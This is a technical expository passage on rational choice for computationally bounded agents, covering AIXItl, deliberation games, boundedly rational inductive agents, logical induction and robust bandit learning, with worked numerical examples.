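The constant factor causes a further problem. On a machine four times as fast, Alice's program may do as well as any other program does on the original, but if Bob also gets the faster machine, she faces a different opponent. Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, warn that approximations which are acceptable for a single agent "can be catastrophic in games". A player whose strategy is only nearly optimal may have a reason to switch, and even a small change of strategy can greatly change the outcome for everybody.

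### How AIXItl surpasses its rivals

AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, avoids the need for a faster machine in the definition by using vastly more computation itself. It compares programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per turn. On each turn, every program must propose an action and claim how much future reward it can expect. Hutter prevents exaggeration by admitting only programs with a proof that their claims never exceed their true expected reward under AIXI's mixture. The agent then works as follows:

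1. Before the first turn, check every possible proof up to some maximum length, and keep the programs that have a valid proof.
2. On each turn, run all these programs for up to t steps each.
3. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

AIXItl's claim is therefore always at least as high as that of any program it considers. This is a narrower guarantee than doing at least as well as every program within the limits, because a program may play very well but be unable to justify a high claim in the time available, or its proof may be too long. Hutter also notes that AIXItl may follow a different program on each turn, so each program has to be able to continue plans that another one started. Taking over another player's game is usually hard in chess, for example.

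AIXItl needs t·2ˡ steps per turn to run all the programs. Checking the proofs, which it does first, takes even longer. This requires about 10³⁴ operations for proofs of up to 100 bits, and useful proofs would normally be much longer.

AIXItl's own program can meet the length limit but not the time limit. Raising the time limit doesn't help, because a version that surpassed all agents using t·2ˡ steps would itself need t·2²ˡ. Hutter had hoped for an agent that used at most t steps and was at least as intelligent as every other such agent, but thought it might not exist. He also notes that AIXI's mixture is not a second player trying to maximise its own utility. So the theorem compares AIXItl with its rivals in the same environment, and doesn't cover two AIXItl agents playing each other.

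### Choosing what to think about

Players can also use their computing time strategically. Larson and Sandholm describe two delivery companies that must each plan efficient routes. Each company can spend its limited time on its own routes, on the other company's, or on a joint plan that pools their vans and deliveries. At a deadline, one company makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for sharing the value of its joint plan. If the other refuses, each uses its own routes.

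If Bob's company knows that it won't make the offer, its best strategy is to work only on its own routes, whatever Alice's company does. It will receive at least the value of those routes, and Alice has no reason to offer more. Suppose each company's own routes are worth 10, a joint plan is worth 24, and computing either one takes all the available time. If Alice is certain to make the offer, she should compute the joint plan, offer Bob 10 and keep 14. If the joint plan were worth only 18, she would keep 8, so she should work on her own routes instead.

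The choice is harder if a coin toss at the deadline decides who makes the offer. If the joint plan is worth 24 and both companies compute it, neither has its own routes to fall back on. Whoever makes the offer can then keep the full 24, so each company expects 12. Switching to its own routes would guarantee a company only 10, so both continue with the joint plan. If both work on their own routes, each gets 10, and a company that switched to the joint plan would expect only half of 14, or 7. Both patterns are equilibria, so neither company can determine the best use of its time without predicting what the other will compute.

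Working out how to deliberate also takes computation. When the companies can't be sure how good their plans will be after each step, Larson and Sandholm's method goes through every state the deliberation might reach. If each of the three planning problems can develop in two ways at every step, their bound on the work needed for a five-step deadline is of the order of 8²⁵, or about 4 × 10²². The model doesn't count any of this computation against the companies.

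Machine games also leave out the work of finding the best program, because the players already know how every program will perform. In bounded optimality, the designer does the search. Halpern and Pass suggest starting each player with a few programs it understands, including one for thinking further. Thinking might produce new programs or better estimates of how the existing ones will perform, and the player could stop whenever the current options seemed good enough. At every stage, the player would choose the best reply among the programs it understood so far. Halpern and Pass were still developing this idea in 2014.

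## Learning to choose with limited computation: digits of pi and an adversarial offer

An agent with limited computing power usually has to find out how well a program performs by trying it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rationality for such an agent. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it sees a finite set of options, chooses one, and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

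### Two problems for an agent that knows all mathematics

In the first problem, one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6. Standard decision theory recommends working out the digit and taking the first option if it is 1. But the calculation is almost certainly too long for anyone to carry out. If nobody can predict such digits better than a coin toss would, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

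Ordinary probability theory can't justify this choice, because the digit is a mathematical fact. The rules of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is 1, that is a mathematical truth, and "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. An agent that knows every logical consequence of what it knows is called *logically omniscient*.

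The second problem is the *simplified adversarial offer*. Option a₀ gives a reward of 1/2. Option a₁ gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ in this problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program is deterministic, and the agent is logically omniscient and always takes the better option. Its choice is then a mathematical fact, so the agent knows what it will choose. If it knows that it will take a₀, it knows that a₁ is worth 1, so it takes a₁. If it knows that it will take a₁, it knows that a₁ is worth 0, so it takes a₀. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent can exist, no matter how fast its computer is.

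Oesterheld and colleagues admit that this offer is extreme and unrealistic. They chose it because it resembles games between rational agents, where each player thinks about what the other will do and a player may profit from proving the other's prediction wrong, as in matching pennies.

Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory can explain, for every problem, how best to spend a fixed amount of computing time, such as ten hours. They state this without a proof, but the argument against a universally best decision theory applies here too, since an environment can compute what any such method would choose and give a higher reward for a different choice.

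They therefore require only that the agent learn. It may bet foolishly on digits of π at first, as long as it eventually treats them as coin tosses.

### Promises, tests and records

In each round t, the agent makes a choice and also states an estimate eₜ of the reward rₜ it will get. It considers a class of hypotheses, such as all programs within a certain running time. A hypothesis also gives two things in each round: a recommended option and a promise pₜ of how much that option will pay. It is a piece of advice on how to act, and it needn't contain any model of the world. The standard uses these definitions:

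1. The agent *does not overestimate* if its average overestimation, (1/T) Σ (eₜ − rₜ), eventually stays below any positive number as T grows.
2. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in a round if the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate.
3. A *test set* for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended.
4. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum of rₜ − pₜ over the test set so far. It goes down when the option pays less than promised.
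5. The agent *covers* a hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely often, or if the record in the rounds of rejection falls towards minus infinity.

A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, does not overestimate its rewards and covers every hypothesis in its class. Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or cover every hypothesis by always estimating 1, since it then never rejects any. To satisfy both conditions, the agent has to earn the reward predicted by the best reliable hypothesis in its class.

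An agent that drops the promises and follows whichever policy has earned the most when tested can be misled, because it decides when to run the tests. Suppose the options alternate between the numbers {0.1, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9}, and the agent gets the number it picks. One policy always picks the largest number. A second picks the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2. If the agent happens to test the first policy only on {0.1, 0.4} and the second only on {0.6, 0.9}, they average 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. Promises prevent this, because the first policy can promise 0.4 in one kind of round and 0.9 in the other, and always earn what it promised.

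### The two problems again

In a repeated version of the first problem, the agent chooses in each round t between a payoff equal to the 2ᵗth binary digit of π and a known payoff xₜ. Suppose xₜ alternates between 0.2 and 0.6. Always taking the digit earns 0.5 per round on average, and always taking xₜ earns 0.4. Taking the digit when xₜ is 0.2 and taking xₜ when it is 0.6 earns 0.55. A BRIA has to learn this third policy, for the following reasons.

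1. Avoiding overestimation is not enough. The agent could take the digit every time and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1.
2. Now add the hypothesis that recommends xₜ and promises xₜ. Its record is always exactly 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least xₜ, and it must earn at least 0.4 on average. It could still do this by always taking xₜ.
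3. Add the hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, about half of those it tests will be 1, so the record rises by 0.01 per test on average. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.49 from some round on. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.
4. In the long run, the estimate is therefore at least the larger of 1/2 and xₜ, which averages 0.55. The agent can't overestimate, so it has to earn this, and it can do so only by making the right choice in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

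A hypothesis that promises 0.8 for the digit loses 0.3 per test on average. The agent may keep rejecting this hypothesis as long as it keeps testing it occasionally.

In the adversarial offer, one hypothesis recommends a₀ and promises 1/2. This promise always holds, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 1/2 and earn at least 1/2 on average. Option a₁ yields 0 whenever the agent takes it. An agent that took a₁ in 1% of rounds would average only 0.495, so the agent must test a₁ less and less often.

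The contradiction disappears because the standard doesn't depend on what a₁ would have paid. Measuring regret would bring it back, since whichever option a deterministic agent takes, the other would have paid 1/2 more. An agent with a private source of randomness can keep its regret low, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require such a source. They also give a version of Newcomb's problem where low regret is a bad aim. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, that option pays 1/4 + p/2 and the second pays p/4 more than that. The expected reward rises from 0.25 at p = 0 to 0.75 at p = 1. But the regret is p²/4, so an agent that minimises regret sets p to 0 and gets 0.25.

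### What such an agent is sure to earn

The argument about xₜ works in general. Suppose every round contains an option that the agent can easily identify and that pays at least some easily computed amount whenever the agent takes it. Then a BRIA whose class contains all efficient hypotheses will earn at least that amount on average in the long run.

In Newcomb's problem, with payoffs scaled to fit between 0 and 1, an agent receives $1,000,000 whenever it takes only the large box. A BRIA therefore learns to take one box, as evidential decision theory recommends. A BRIA also handles the choice between $5 and $10. An agent that acts on proofs may never learn the value of taking the $10, but a BRIA has to test a hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a $10 reward.

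Similarly, if an option's payoffs are independent random draws and the agent can compute their means, a BRIA earns at least the average of those means. The digits of π aren't independent random draws, so Oesterheld and colleagues use a weaker notion of randomness. A sequence counts as random for a given amount of computing time if no method within that limit can pick out, in advance, an infinite set of rounds where the average differs from the stated mean. If the agent stays within the limit, its way of choosing when to test the option is one such method, so its tests can't give a misleading average, and it learns to value the option at its mean.

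### An auction that produces the choices

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by holding an auction in every round.

1. Each hypothesis has some wealth, which starts at 0, and receives a small allowance every round.
2. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or all its wealth if that is less.
3. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and states the winning bid as its estimate.
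4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

In one suitable scheme, hypothesis number i gets an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n, starting once n is greater than i. Suppose the agent faces the adversarial offer, hypothesis 1 promises 1/2 for a₀, and hypothesis 2 promises 1 for a₁. Hypothesis 1 soon has enough wealth to bid 1/2, and then wins almost every round, paying 1/2 and getting 1/2 back. Hypothesis 2 saves its allowance until it has slightly more than 1/2, wins a single round, receives nothing, and starts saving again. Because the allowances shrink, the round number of each of its wins is about 7.4 times that of the one before.

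The agent can't keep overestimating for long, because its total overestimation equals the bidders' total loss. The bidders' wealth never goes below zero, so they can't lose more than their allowances. Over the first million rounds the allowances add up to less than 24, so the average overestimation is below 0.000024 per round. Coverage follows because each hypothesis receives an unlimited allowance in the long run, so one that still can't afford to bid what it promises must have lost all that money in tests.

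Only finitely many hypotheses are active in any round, so the agent can run all of them. It needs more computing time than its hypotheses do, by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like, whereas AIXItl needs 2ˡ times as much as its rivals. The agent does need some extra time. If it were only as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could run the agent's program, recommend a different option, and promise 1 whenever the agent estimated less. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

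So a BRIA always lies slightly outside the class of programs it learns from. This is a smaller problem than it was for AIXI, whose hypotheses have to describe the other players, because the theorems about BRIAs don't require a grain of truth. Even if an opponent is too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe, its responses may make some simple advice reliable, and the agent will then benefit from that advice.

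### Two such agents in the prisoner's dilemma

When two BRIAs play the same game over and over, each is sure of getting at least its floor in the long run, which is the most that a single fixed move can guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, the floor is 1. (Dividing every payoff by 5 would bring them into the range the theory requires.)

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Take any *correlated* outcome, meaning a probability for each pair of moves, which allows the players to coordinate. If it gives both players more than their floors, some pair of BRIAs will play with frequencies as close to it as we like, whatever hypotheses they have to cover. For mutual cooperation, the construction could look like this:

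1. Alice and Bob share a source of random numbers. In 96% of rounds both cooperate, and neither tests anything.
2. The other 4% are for tests, with 1% for each move of each player. When Alice tests a move, Bob makes the reply that is worst for her, which is to defect. She does the same to him.
3. Alice always estimates 2.5. She earns 0.96 × 3 + 0.01 × (0 + 1 + 5 + 1) = 2.95 on average, so she doesn't overestimate.
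4. Any hypothesis that promises more than 2.5 gets its tests only when Bob is defecting, so it earns Alice at most 1. Its record falls by more than 1.5 each time, and she can reject it forever.

Alice would get 5 by defecting in any of the cooperative rounds, but she never defects in those rounds. The definition of coverage allows this because it doesn't require the agent to choose its tests fairly. Even a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 2.9 gets a very poor record here, although cooperating nearly always yields 3.

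BRIAs aim only at the reward in the current round, so they don't cooperate to protect future rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this cooperation with fictitious play and learning by regret, which always end in defection. But the proof shows only that cooperating pairs exist. Someone has to build both players around the same outcome and give them shared random numbers, much as two people have to submit the same CliqueBot. Two BRIAs designed independently might do something else. Pairs of BRIAs can also defect almost constantly or reach the lopsided deal in which Alice gets 1.2 and Bob gets 4.2.

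The floor can be low: in matching pennies, a fixed move guarantees only −1, although a player can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing a coin the opponent can't predict. The folk theorem therefore allows pairs of BRIAs in which one loses nearly every round.

The standard determines play much more fully against an exact copy. If Bob runs Alice's deterministic program on the same information, she gets 3 every time she cooperates. By the theorem on guaranteed payoffs, she must then average at least 3, so both must cooperate in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Neither needs beliefs about whether they are copies, and neither has to suppose that a program with a fixed output had produced a different one.

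### The same idea applied to beliefs

The theory of BRIAs grew partly out of *logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues developed to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They treat a statement's probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.3 means traders can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes more and more theorems.

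A trader *exploits* the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount, with both judged by the theorems published so far. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its losses would grow by 50 cents a day until the proof appeared, and from then on its profit would grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a series of prices that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a program that produces such prices.

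Among other things, this condition makes the probabilities logically consistent in the limit, and the inductor often learns a pattern among true statements long before it could check each one. If late digits of π are hard to predict, it gives a probability of about 10% to "the nth decimal digit is 7" for large n. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that limited reasoners need a weaker version of the usual rule against accepting sure losses. Logical induction supplies one by considering only traders with limited computing time.

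It also handles a problem similar to the adversarial offer, in which a statement is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would profit by buying at any price below 50 cents and by selling at any higher price. Garrabrant and colleagues require the size of each trade to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. The market can then settle at about 50 cents.

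*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical inductors in games between programs. A FairBot with a limited proof search either finds a proof that its opponent cooperates or doesn't. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation and keep revising it as the search continued.

Good beliefs alone don't lead to good choices. Oesterheld and colleagues report a flaw in the obvious design, an agent that consults the market about what each action would earn and takes the best one. The flaw, which Garrabrant identified, is that the market never tests claims about actions the agent doesn't take. In the choice between $5 and $10, a rich trader can bet that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent then takes the $5, which voids the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet again. In the auction for BRIAs, bidders pay for the right to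 decide what the agent does. When a bidder who promises $10 wins, the agent takes the $10 and everyone can see the result.

In exchange, BRIAs lack the logical consistency of a logical inductor's beliefs. Whether one standard could give both is an open question. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build BRIAs from logical inductors by adding some pseudo-randomness.

### How long it takes, and how far ahead it looks

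All of these guarantees hold only in the limit, and an agent can take extremely long to get close to it. Under the allowance scheme above, suppose the best advice is hypothesis number 1,000, and an inferior rival bids 0.3 in every round. Hypothesis 1,000 receives only 10⁻⁶/n in round n, so it needs more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰⁰ rounds to save enough to win once. A more generous allowance of 1/(√n·i²) would reduce this to about 23 billion rounds, but would let the agent overestimate by more along the way.

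Logical induction has the same weakness. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

BRIAs are also short-sighted. Suppose one plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat. Defecting is certain to yield 5 after a round in which the agent cooperated, and 1 after a round in which it defected. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises exactly these payoffs is always correct, so the agent has to match it, which it can do only by defecting in nearly every round. It ends up with an average payoff of 1, when it could have had 3 by always cooperating.

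Short-sightedness also makes testing risky. The agent will keep testing a hypothesis that promises 1 for an option unless the agent's own estimates rise to 1. If the option leads into a trap, a single test ruins all later rounds, and a BRIA ignores those rounds when it decides to run the test.

An auction that accounts for later rewards might help. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a "deep market" in which each round's winner pays its bid to the previous winner. A bidder can then profit from an action with no immediate reward if the action leads to a situation that the next bidder will pay well for. In equilibrium, bids should therefore reflect long-run value. The paper revives an older idea from machine learning, but it is a proposal and has no counterparts to the theorems about BRIAs.

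Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study the speed of learning in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. They consider the grain of truth problem still open despite the progress with reflective oracles. Their learner takes the infra-Bayesian approach of aiming for the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees.

Appel and Kosoy had left open whether a polynomial-time learner could keep its total regret on the order of √T in that setting. Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case. Choices and outcomes are points inside two balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the choice to the average outcome. An adversary can pick any outcomes that fit the equations. In a simpler version of their method, the learner repeats one choice for a block of rounds, averages the outcomes to reduce the noise, and adds the average to its model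 of what can happen. It then makes the choice with the best worst case under that model, or tries a choice the model doesn't yet cover.

This result gives a bound for every finite number of rounds, which the theory of BRIAs does not, but it covers a far narrower class of hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small extensions of their special case are NP-hard, so a fast learner for them is unlikely to exist.
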